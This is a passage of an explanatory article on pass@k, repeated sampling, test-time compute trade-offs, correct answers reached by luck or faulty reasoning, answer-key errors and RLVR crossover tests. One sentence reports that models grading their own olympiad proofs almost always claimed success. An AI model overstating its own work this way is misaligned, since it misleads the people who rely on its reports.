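Llama-3-70B-Instruct has about nine times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so one of its samples takes about as much compute as nine from the smaller model. The table uses Brown and colleagues' fitted coverage curves for MATH and the accuracy at which selection without the answer key levelled off.

| Samples | Cost | At least one right answer | Right answer returned |
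|---|---|---|---|
| One from the 8B model | 1 | 26% | 26% |
| Nine from the 8B model | 9 | 60% | about 41%, even with thousands of samples |
| One from the 70B model | 9 | 47% | 47% |

Both ways of using nine units of compute improve on a single answer from the small model. Eight more samples from the small model add 33 points of coverage, but selection turns only about 15 of those points into returned answers. The large model adds 21 points, all of them in the answer it returns. The small model is better for someone who can check answers, and the large model is better for someone who needs a single answer and has only these selection methods.

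Which model uses compute more efficiently depends on the task. According to the fitted curves, the 8B model needs about four samples to match one from the 70B model on MATH, and about 51 on CodeContests, the programming benchmark. Nine 8B samples take the same compute as one 70B sample, so the 8B model is more efficient on MATH and less efficient on CodeContests. Brown and colleagues found that the 8B model had higher coverage at every compute budget on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean proofs of MiniF2F, while the 70B model was almost always more efficient on CodeContests.

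Nine is also a low estimate, because the small model reads the prompt only once. If the large model costs r times as much per token, the prompt has P tokens and each answer has D, the number of small samples for the price of one large sample is

k = r + (r − 1) × P / D

With r = 9 and a prompt as long as the answer, this gives 17 samples, and the 8B model's fitted coverage rises to 67%.

Prices can differ more than operation counts do. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, Brown and colleagues paid $0.0072 per attempt for the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and $0.13 for GPT-4o. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. They used the unit tests supplied with each bug to identify successful attempts, so choosing among attempts did not reduce the gain.

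### Searching and revising

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared independent sampling with two other ways to use a compute budget, testing a version of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH500.

One alternative was beam search. The model writes several versions of the first step, a step-level verifier scores them, and the model writes several continuations of each of the best few. This beat best-of-N at small compute budgets but often did worse at larger ones, because the search favored steps that scored well without helping to solve the problem. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others shrank to one or two steps.

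The other alternative was revision, in which the model sees its earlier answers and tries again. Ordinary prompting had not made models good at this, so the researchers finetuned PaLM 2 on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. The finetuned model still turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers chose the final answer from the whole chain, by a vote or with a verifier. With this selection step, N revisions in a row did slightly better than N independent samples.

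Snell and colleagues divided problems into five difficulty groups by the model's own pass@1 over 2,048 samples, and found that the best method depended on difficulty. Revision alone worked best on easier problems, where the first attempt was often nearly right, and a mixture of fresh starts and revisions worked best on harder ones. In the hardest group, no search method made much progress. When they picked the best strategy for each group, 64 samples with revision outperformed 256 independent ones. With beam search and best-of-N as the options, 16 samples nearly matched 64.

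These savings leave out the compute used to estimate the difficulty. The estimate took 2,048 samples per problem, far more than the 192 that the strategy saved, and the version that used a verifier's scores instead of the answer key needed just as many. The method saves compute overall only if the estimate takes much less, as with the probe of Yang and colleagues, which predicts p before the model writes anything.

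Snell and colleagues also asked when extra test-time compute is better than a larger model. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each training token, and answering takes about 2 for each token written. A model with M times as many parameters costs M times as much on both counts. For the same total, the small model can multiply its answering compute by

M + 3 × (M − 1) × (training tokens / tokens written in use)

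The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters as the small one. If the model generates 22 times as many tokens in use as it was trained on, the compute budget allows the small model only 16 samples per question. If it generates 0.16 times as many, the budget allows about 258. Extra test-time compute worked better on easy and medium problems or with light use, and the larger model worked better on the hardest problems or with heavy use.

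*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme result, in which a 1-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH500. The method again had to suit the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Generating a token with the large model takes about 405 times as much compute, so the small model can generate hundreds of samples with the same compute, or fewer if a verifier checks them.

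### Longer reasoning in one sample

Newer reasoning models check and revise their work within a single sample, so a user can also spend compute by letting them think longer. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its thinking, they replaced it with the word "Wait". In one test on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens.

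The researchers' explanation is that each forced continuation makes the final answer more variable. This helps at first, when the model's usual answer is wrong and some of the new ones are right, but eventually the answers spread over too many possibilities. Dividing the same budget among several independent chains and taking a majority vote gave up to 22% higher accuracy at 16,000 tokens. The separate chains also use slightly less compute by the formula above, since each has a shorter context to process. The experiment forced the models to continue after they had finished, so it does not show that long reasoning harms a model that has learned to use it.

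*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent samples with repeated answering, in which the model saw one or all of its previous solutions and was asked to answer again, for up to eight rounds. Independent samples with a majority vote did better on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-14B, a distilled DeepSeek model and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Within repeated answering, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than a request to find and fix mistakes.

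They tested three possible reasons for the gap:

- **Voting.** Only the independent samples had a vote, so the researchers added one to the chains. It did not close the gap. With a perfect verifier, which turns the comparison into one of pass@k, the gap remained or grew.
- **Long contexts.** They put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of programming questions. Gemini's accuracy stayed at 61% to 63%.
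- **Less exploration.** Models thought much less once they had seen an earlier solution, on average for under 2,000 tokens by the later rounds of one programming test. They often repeated themselves. On one AIME problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B used the same faulty argument in its seventh and eighth attempts and answered 147 both times.

Gu and colleagues conclude that a lack of exploration is a main reason the chains do worse than independent samples. They gave each method the same number of solutions, but the chains wrote fewer thinking tokens, so part of the advantage of independent samples may come from using more compute. In 2024, Snell and colleagues instead saw a small advantage for revision. Their model was specially trained to correct wrong answers, while Gu and colleagues relied on prompts.

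A model can also work in parallel within a single answer. *Parason* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that splits its reasoning into branches and then combines them. With at most 2,048 tokens on the longest path, it solved 34.7% of AIME 2024, compared with 16.8% for a version that had only the initial supervised training. The limit reflects how long the user waits but excludes tokens on the other branches, so the two versions may have used different amounts of compute.

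### Three scores for o1

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, an early reasoning model, with three scores on the AIME 2024 exams.

| Method | Score | Average per 15-problem exam |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 74% | 11.1 |
| Consensus of 64 samples | 83% | 12.5 |
| Best of 1,000 samples, ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% | 13.9 |

OpenAI labels the first score pass@1. For the second, a vote chose the answer from 64 samples, and for the third, a scoring function chose it from 1,000, so these scores are not pass@64 or pass@1,000. Each step added about 1.4 problems per exam. The first step took 64 times as many samples, and the second multiplied that number by almost 16 and added the scoring.

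o1 reached 93% with a thousand attempts and a scoring function, so a user who asks once should expect something closer to 74%. Even the 74% was measured at o1's maximum test-time compute, which OpenAI used unless it stated otherwise. OpenAI's chart shows single-sample accuracy rising steadily with the compute spent on thinking, which did not happen with the forced continuations that Ghosal and colleagues studied.

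The gain from voting varied with the model and the subject. On AIME, taking the consensus of 64 answers added 4 points for GPT-4o, 12 for o1-preview and 9 for o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it added less than one point for o1. OpenAI's page gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% in the text and 9.3% for pass@1 in the appendix, so its single-answer results are not fully consistent.

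### Training a model for repeated sampling

If a developer knows that users will draw many samples, it may pay to train a different model. The Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, a common guide to dividing a training budget between model size and data, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. It takes no account of what the model costs to use. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add a second budget for sampling:

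training: 6 × parameters × training tokens

sampling: 2 × parameters × k

With the sampling budget fixed, halving the parameter count doubles k. The researchers predicted pass@k from model size, training tokens and k, partly with the same kind of Beta distribution that Kazdan and colleagues used for forecasts. They fitted their formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The best choice was consistently a much smaller model trained on far more data than Chinchilla recommends.

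The table compares the best such model with the best Chinchilla-style model at the same training and sampling budgets. The sampling formula gives the values of k.

| Task | Small model, long training | Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 49.9% (37 million parameters, k = 27) | 27.3% (455 million, k = 2) |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 57.9% (37 million, k = 27) | 18.4% (901 million, k = 1) |
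| Simple knowledge questions | 14.6% (84 million, k = 12) | 5.8% (901 million, k = 1) |

With the same training budget, the model with 37 million parameters saw about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and the one with 455 million saw about 9 billion, or 21 per parameter. The small models also did better on the other five tasks, though some of those scores were close to zero for both. The advantage persisted after finetuning on three of the tasks, although models that have trained for very long are harder to finetune.

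The largest of these models is very small by current standards, and none of the tasks was GSM8K or MATH, so the size of the effect for mathematical reasoning is unknown. The sampling formula also leaves out the prompt and the length of the answer. Most importantly, the scores are pass@k, so a developer whose users need one answer would gain less from 27 weak samples than the table suggests. Developers already train small models on more tokens than Chinchilla recommends, mainly to reduce the compute needed for each answer. For example, Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter.

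### How the budget changes a ranking

The Llama example shows that a ranking can depend on whether k or compute is held fixed. With eight samples each, the 70B model covers 75% of MATH and the 8B model covers 58%, but at equal compute the 8B model is ahead.

Even when two models get the same number of samples, which one scores higher can depend on k. Suppose one model has a 0.3 chance of solving each problem on each try, and another always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest. The first model trails 30% to 40% at k = 1 but leads 51% to 40% at k = 2.

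Hariri and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for their 20 reasoning models on four contests of 30 problems each. Their reference ranking ordered the models by average accuracy over 80 attempts. They used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with this reference. Tau is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models the same way, and it falls as more pairs swap places. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.79 means that about 20 pairs are in the opposite order, ignoring ties.

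| Ranking | Agreement (tau) | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem, HMMT 2025 | 0.79 | about 20 |
| One attempt per problem, all four contests together | 0.87 | about 13 |
| One attempt at temperature 0, depending on the contest | 0.64 to 0.77 | about 22 to 35 |
| Pass@2 from all 80 attempts, HMMT 2025 | 0.94 | about 6 |

HMMT 2025, a university-run contest for school students, was the hardest of the four, with an average accuracy of 33%. Using pass@2 instead of average accuracy changed the order there less than using one attempt instead of 80. The comparison does not cover Test@8 or Test@32, where the curves can differ more in shape. The disagreement at temperature 0 was largest on HMMT. The researchers suggest that always taking the most likely token explores too little on hard problems, while random sampling sometimes finds another route to the answer.

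### Making the samples differ

Independent samples often repeat the same mistake, and each repeat uses as much compute as a new idea would. Brown and colleagues varied their samples only by using a positive temperature, and they suggested adding other sources of variety. For example, the programming system AlphaCode gives different samples different descriptive tags.

*Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (Lamont, Walder and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for diffusion language models, which write a text over several passes. At each pass, the method summarises every unfinished sample as a list of the tokens it contains or is likely to contain. For each sample after the first, it adjusts the token scores to enlarge the part of the list that earlier samples do not cover. The adjustment is weaker for samples in which the model has little confidence, and it fades towards the end, when the model fills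 in details.

They tested the method on the first 200 GSM8K problems with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, drawing 16 samples per problem and repeating each experiment eight times. The table gives the pass@16 at each temperature, using the best strength tested for the new method.

| Temperature | Ordinary sampling | Diverse sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| 0.5 | 74.8% | 87.8% |
| 1.0 | 81.3% | 87.9% |
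| 1.5 | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| 2.0 | 76.5% | 87.5% |

At temperature 0, ordinary sampling writes the same solution 16 times, so its pass@16 equals its pass@1. The fairest comparison uses the best temperature for each method. Ordinary sampling then scores 83.4% and the other method 88.6%, a gain of about ten problems out of 200 for about 6% more time. The true gain may be slightly smaller because the researchers chose the strength from the same results they report, but most of the stronger settings beat ordinary sampling by several points.

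Individual samples became slightly less accurate because the method pushes the model towards less likely solutions. It is therefore more useful to someone who can check answers than to someone who will read only one. The samples depend on each other, so neither 1 − (1 − p)^k nor the 2021 estimator applies, and Lamont and colleagues instead counted the problems with at least one success in a batch.

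Diverse sampling's advantage disappears with enough samples. With 640 samples per problem across all five temperatures and eight runs, ordinary sampling solved 198 of the 200 problems at least once, and diverse sampling solved 192 to 197, depending on its strength.

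## From 2024: correct final answers from guesses or faulty reasoning

Pass@k on GSM8K, MATH and AIME depends only on final answers, so a model can get credit by guessing or by making mistakes that happen to cancel out. With k samples, the model has k chances to reach the correct answer this way, and one is enough for the problem to count as solved.

### Guessing an AIME answer

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random is right one time in 1,000, so its pass@k is 1 − 0.999^k. With 1,024 samples per problem, its pass@k is 64%, which means that on average at least one sample is correct on about 19 of the 30 problems in a year's test set.

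A model can guess better than this because the problem usually rules out most of the thousand possible answers. One AIME 2024 problem describes a town whose 900 residents all own a bag of candy hearts. Of these residents, 195 also own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. The problem also states that 437 residents own exactly two of the four things and 234 own exactly three, and the question is how many own all four. Only someone with a diamond ring can own all four, so the answer is at most 195. A model that guesses at random from 0 to 195 has a one in 196 chance of giving the correct answer, 73.

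| k | Guess from 0 to 999 | Guess from 0 to 195 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| 32 | 3.2% | 15.1% |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | 99.5% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to remove the AIME 2024 problems that a model can guess. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each question several times without writing out any reasoning. They treated a problem as guessable and dropped it if the model was right at least once but in fewer than 5% of tries. They kept the problems it answered correctly more often, because those were probably easy. The filter removed 12 of the 30 problems. The test is rough, since a model given more tries will hit more answers by chance.

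Lucky answers raise pass@k most on problems that the model can rarely solve by sound reasoning. Let s be the chance that a sample is right through sound reasoning and g the chance that it is right by luck. If s is 30% and g is 1%, pass@32 is practically 100% with or without the lucky answers. If s is zero and g is still 1%, pass@32 is 27.5% and pass@1024 is practically 100%. Most of the growth in pass@k at large k comes from problems with a very small p, so lucky answers can distort the score most at large k.

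Some correct answers come from faulty reasoning rather than guesses. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the flawed solutions of a small Qwen model into types. In one type, the mistake does not affect the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. In another, the model divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and x turns out to be 2. The "miracle steps" in the title are correct expressions that appear suddenly after invalid steps.

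### Reading the solutions by hand

To tell how often a correct final answer comes from a guess or faulty reasoning, someone has to read the solutions. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K samples in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had matched the answer key. They grouped the problems by the share of samples that were correct and read three samples for each problem they checked.

| Correct samples | Problems in group | Samples read | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning | Matched a wrong key |
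|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10% to 25% | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25% to 75% | 29 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75% to 100% | 84 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Excluding the three samples that matched an incorrect answer key, 96 of 102 samples had sound reasoning. Even in the hardest group, 11 of 12 did, but those 12 samples come from only four problems.

Yue and colleagues examined hard problems, those that a model answered correctly in some samples but fewer than 5%. They read every solution with a correct final answer to see whether each problem had at least one sound solution. On GSM8K, the base model answered 25 such problems correctly, and 24 of them had a sound solution. On the filtered AIME 2024 set, it answered seven correctly. They excluded one because its solution skipped too many steps to judge, and five of the other six had a sound solution. After reinforcement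 learning, the figures were 23 of 25 on GSM8K and 4 of 6 on AIME 2024.

These checks are good evidence that small models can reason their way to rare correct answers on GSM8K, but the evidence on AIME is much weaker. If the six AIME problems are a random draw from a larger pool, five successes are compatible with a true share anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. For the 24 successes in 25 on GSM8K, the range is 80% to almost 100%.

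Brown and colleagues estimated the share of correct answers that have sound reasoning, while Yue and colleagues checked whether each problem had at least one sound solution. A model that solves a problem in just under 5% of 1,024 samples produces about 50 correct answers. Even if each had only a 10% chance of being sound, the chance of finding at least one sound solution would be 99.5%. One sound solution is enough to show that the model can solve the problem, but one picked at random from the 50 would usually have flawed reasoning.

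Human readers differ in what they accept as correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions as examples of it, including one for the problem about the 900 residents. The model's method in that solution is right, but it makes two arithmetic errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both results are 100 too low, and the next step subtracts one from the other, so the errors cancel and the model arrives at the correct answer, 73.

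### Harder problems and stricter readers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check the solutions of six open models on MATH, AIME and Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The checkers looked for skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, but could ignore slips that didn't affect the answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose with benchmark difficulty. On AIME, the general-purpose Llama models had a higher share of these answers than the Qwen models trained for mathematics. The share was higher for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than for a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

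The same experiments compared pass@N with best-of-N, in which a verifier picks the answer. On AIME, pass@N was far higher when a program marked the final answers, but the gap was smaller when people checked the reasoning. So part of the accuracy that verifiers seem to miss comes from solutions that a good verifier should reject. The researchers did not test models that reason at length.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did test such models. They collected QwQ-32B's and DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 146 competition problems with a final answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning in three rounds of review.

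| Source of problems | Correct answers | Sound reasoning among them |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary contest of the Chinese olympiad | 52 of 59 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 of 31 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a collection of online problems | 52 of 56 | 30 |
| Total | 117 of 146 | 58 (49.6%) |

The students applied a stricter standard than a reader of GSM8K solutions needs. Every step had to follow from the ones before it, and a solution failed if the model had found the answer by spotting a pattern in a few cases. Spotting a pattern is sensible in a contest that marks only the answer, but it doesn't prove that the answer is right. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), another study of olympiad solutions, found that proof by example and trial and error were more common in solutions that include a final answer. The 49.6% therefore means that a correct answer is poor evidence of a complete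 argument on olympiad problems, but not that half of the answers were blind guesses.

### Errors in the answer key and the checker

The three samples that matched a wrong answer key all came from one GSM8K problem. Johnny's father bets on three horse races, losing $5 on the first, winning $11 on the second and losing 1.5 times his second-race winnings on the third. The question is how much he lost per race on average. The third loss is $16.50, so he lost $10.50 in all, or $3.50 per race. The reference solution multiplies 1.5 by 10 instead of 11 and gets $3. Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes answered 3, while the 70-billion-parameter model never did in 10,000 attempts, so only the weaker model got credit.

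Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 300 GSM8K questions for errors by inspecting every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. They removed 26 badly written questions and corrected one answer. This cut the average number of wrong answers per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so the benchmark itself caused about half of the apparent failures. The number of bad questions may be higher, because this method misses a bad question if every model's answer matches the key.

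*KisMATH* (2025) reports a lower rate, about 2%. It compared the answers of OpenAI's o3 with the answer key on 1,000 test problems and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions. Vendrow and colleagues wanted every remaining error to be the model's fault, so they probably removed more borderline questions. A later audit, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), found invalid questions that they had missed.

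Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys affect the pass@k curve differently. In one GSM8K question, Mr. Sylas has ten stalls of 20 cows each and divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The question asks how many cows are in eight of them. The answer is 176 with twenty stalls and 192 with ten. If a model chooses the reading that matches the answer key one time in five, its Test@1 on that question is 20% and its Test@32 is 99.9%. A wrong answer key usually keeps the score at zero for every k, unless the model makes the same mistake as the key.

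Checker errors have similar effects. *ASyMOB* (2025) describes a problem in OlympiadBench, another competition benchmark, whose answer is ½√x. The key lists it as "½, √x", and the extra comma makes automatic checkers reject correct answers, however many samples the model draws. Other checker failures matter less as k grows. On GSM8K, Brown and colleagues' program reads whatever follows four hash signs, so a right answer without them counts as wrong. Yue and colleagues found that base models often ignore the required format when the prompt has no worked examples, but produce correctly formatted solutions given enough samples. In such cases, test@1 measures formatting as well as mathematics.

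These errors matter more when scores are close to 100%. Versions of DeepSeekMath, a model with 7 billion parameters, exceed 99% on MATH500 by pass@1024, which leaves fewer than five problems unsolved. If a model reaches the correct answer by luck in one sample out of 200, 1,024 samples will include it 99.4% of the time. The score therefore can't show that these models reason correctly on 99% of the problems, and a few errors in the answer key would be enough to change the order of two models.

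### Proofs that a computer checks

A model can't pass a Lean problem by guessing the final answer, because the answer is already in the statement it has to prove. One miniF2F problem describes a solid whose volume is a third of its base area times its height, with a base area of 30 and a height of 6.5, and asks for a proof that the volume is 65. A sample that guessed 65 would pass on MATH, but in Lean the model has to write a proof, and Lean checks every step. A model may still find the right commands by luck, but any proof that passes is valid.

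Models can fail a Lean proof because they write Lean badly, so Lean scores don't directly measure how many MATH answers come from faulty reasoning. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) sorted 23,884 failed attempts on miniF2F. About 18% left part of the statement unproved, 11% used the wrong type of object and 8% contained syntax errors. Brown and colleagues limited Lean proofs to 200 tokens and ordinary solutions to 512.

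Lean checks the proof against the formal statement, which may differ from the original problem. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found differences between the two in more than half of the 488 miniF2F problems. Some formal versions left out part of the question or added a helpful assumption, and 16 problems could not be proved as written. In one experiment, one model translated the ordinary-language problems into Lean and another had 32 attempts at each proof. The best pair of models proved 77.5% of the test problems, or 49.2% without credit for proofs of greatly simplified statements. On a corrected version of the benchmark, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%.

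A valid proof is also weak evidence that a prover can solve similar problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that four recent Lean provers all solved the same 83% of the miniF2F test problems. The provers failed on altered versions of some problems they had solved.

### Grading the reasoning automatically

Most MATH and AIME solutions are written in ordinary language, so only a language model can grade their reasoning automatically. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two open models were poor at spotting flawed solutions with correct answers. Models are also unreliable judges of their own work. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which graded full proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the models almost always claimed to have solved the problems.

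Guo and colleagues improved the grading with ParaStepVerifier, a program that divides a solution into steps and gives a model one step at a time, together with the problem and the rest of the solution. The model checks whether the step follows from the earlier ones and looks for errors on a list, such as guessing and circular reasoning. The solution passes only if every step does. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the grader, this raised the F1 score from 75.9% to 83.4%. The F1 score is high only if the program finds most of the flawed solutions and raises few false alarms.

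Researchers can use such a grader to reward sound reasoning in training, or to calculate a stricter pass@k, called CoT-Pass@k, that also requires the reasoning to be correct. The grader can then make a mistake on any of the k samples. If a model reaches the right answer by luck in 1% of samples, never solves the problem soundly, and the grader accepts 20% of flawed solutions, each sample passes with probability 0.2%. CoT-Pass@32 is then 6.2%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary pass@32, but CoT-Pass@1024 is still 87%.

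## From 2025: base models against models trained by reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues did their hand checks as part of a larger argument about training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes samples for problems with known answers, and training makes the samples that pass an automatic check more likely. This method drove much of the progress of reasoning models such as o1. Yue and colleagues asked whether RLVR also teaches a model to solve problems that its base model, the model before this training, could not solve.

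"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" treats pass@k at large k as the boundary of what a model can solve. A problem counts as within the model's reach if at least one of 1,024 samples is right, so new reasoning ability should raise pass@k at large k. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises pass@1 but does not extend this boundary, and often narrows it.

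### The base model catches up

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with the SimpleRL-Zoo models, which other researchers had trained from them by RLVR on GSM8K and MATH. The six benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024, OlympiadBench and a set of quantitative questions named after Google's Minerva models. Both models in a pair got the same prompt without worked examples, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem on AMC and AIME and mostly 128 elsewhere, and calculated pass@k with the unbiased estimator from 2021.

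The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at some k in the tens or hundreds, called the crossover. On the Minerva questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Even Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1 on AIME 2024, fell behind at larger k.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several stages on those problems, 821 similar ones and MATH500.

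| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1, pass@256 | Similar new problems: pass@1, pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9%, 67.2% | 10.2%, 69.1% | 34.5%, 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1%, 66.3% | 25.1%, 68.3% | 74.4%, 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6%, 65.3% | 27.1%, 66.6% | 75.4%, 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5%, 64.3% | 28.3%, 63.9% | 76.3%, 95.4% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the similar new problems, pass@1 rose by only three points and pass@256 fell by more than four, so the model seems mainly to have learned its training problems during these steps.

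The first 150 training steps more than doubled pass@1 on MATH500 and left pass@256 one point above the base model's. The researchers also tried five other RLVR algorithms. Across the six algorithms and three problem sets, the trained model had the higher pass@256 in 10 of 18 comparisons, including all six on MATH500, though scores there were already close to 100%.

Yue and colleagues offered further evidence that RLVR adds nothing new. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained counterpart solved 19, all among those 23. The trained model's solutions to two AIME problems were also highly probable under the base model. But two problems are a small sample, and because a model gives every text some probability, it is hard to say when a solution is absent from the base model. However, a model trained on solutions written by the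 much larger DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly above its base model at every k, so training can raise the whole curve.

### Problems that give no training signal

The SimpleRL-Zoo models learned with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR algorithm. For each problem the model writes a group of samples, and each sample gets a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates

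advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

and makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight samples are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right sample gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify this as a reason why RLVR struggles to extend a model's reach, because the hardest problems give it nothing to learn from.

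With groups of eight, a problem with p = 30% produces an all-wrong group 6% of the time, and one with p = 1% does so 92% of the time. Updates from other problems can still raise or lower p on a problem whose groups are all wrong. If p falls from 1% to 0.01%, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@256 on that problem falls from 92% to 2.5%.

This explains how a crossover could happen. Whether the published curves cross is a statistical question, separate from whether a crossing means that the model has lost an ability.

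### Testing whether two curves cross

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested crossovers with the difference between two models on the same problems:

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model

For each problem, the numbers of correct samples from the two models give an unbiased estimate of the difference in pass@k, and the average of these estimates over all problems estimates D(k). If there is a crossover, D(k) is positive at some k and negative at a larger k.

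Separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossover. Neighbouring points share their samples, so thirty in a row below zero may reflect the same chance error. Searching 128 values of k for one whose error bar lies below zero also creates many opportunities for a false positive. Finally, a crossover requires both a gain at one k and a loss at another, and separate error bars don't test the two together.

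Yang therefore calculated a band that contains the whole true curve with 95% probability. To set its width, a program repeatedly simulates chance variation. It multiplies each problem's deviation from the average curve by a random number, adds up the results and records the simulated curve's greatest distance from zero, measured in standard errors. Each problem keeps the same random number at every k, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring points. The band is just wide enough to cover 95% of the simulated curves. The data support a crossover if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

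Sharing the random numbers makes the test more sensitive. In simulations based on one pair of models, it detected a true loss 22% of the time, compared with 11% for a standard correction that treats each k as a separate test.

### One of nine public models

Yang applied the test to nine public RLVR models and their base models, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per sample. The 1,000 problems were MATH500 and 500 problems from the DeepScaleR training data. For six models, the estimated curves crossed at values of k between 25 and 74. Only the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model met the criterion. Its band dropped below zero at k = 114, by less than a tenth of a point, and the result did not hold after a correction for testing several models.

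Four of the nine were SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. All four curves crossed those of the base models, and the three models built on Qwen2.5 ended 1.7 to 2.5 points behind at k = 128, so the estimates agree with the earlier finding in direction. The new test did not include the Minerva questions, on which Yue and colleagues had reported the 9-point gap.

A difference may also lack statistical support because there is too little data. For ProRL-1.5B, which had unusually long RLVR training, the test had only a 21% chance of detecting the small loss that the data suggested. Raising this chance to 80% would take 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps more than adding samples per problem, as it does for reducing the noise in a single score. In simulations of DeepScaleR with about a million samples in total, the test had an 88% chance of detecting the loss with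 4,000 problems and 128 samples each, and a 49% chance with 1,000 problems and 512 samples each.

### What the token limit does

A sample that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, and base models reach the limit more often. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

| Token limit | Base samples cut off | DeepScaleR samples cut off | D(1) | D at the largest k | Crossover |
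|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | visible but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | supported |

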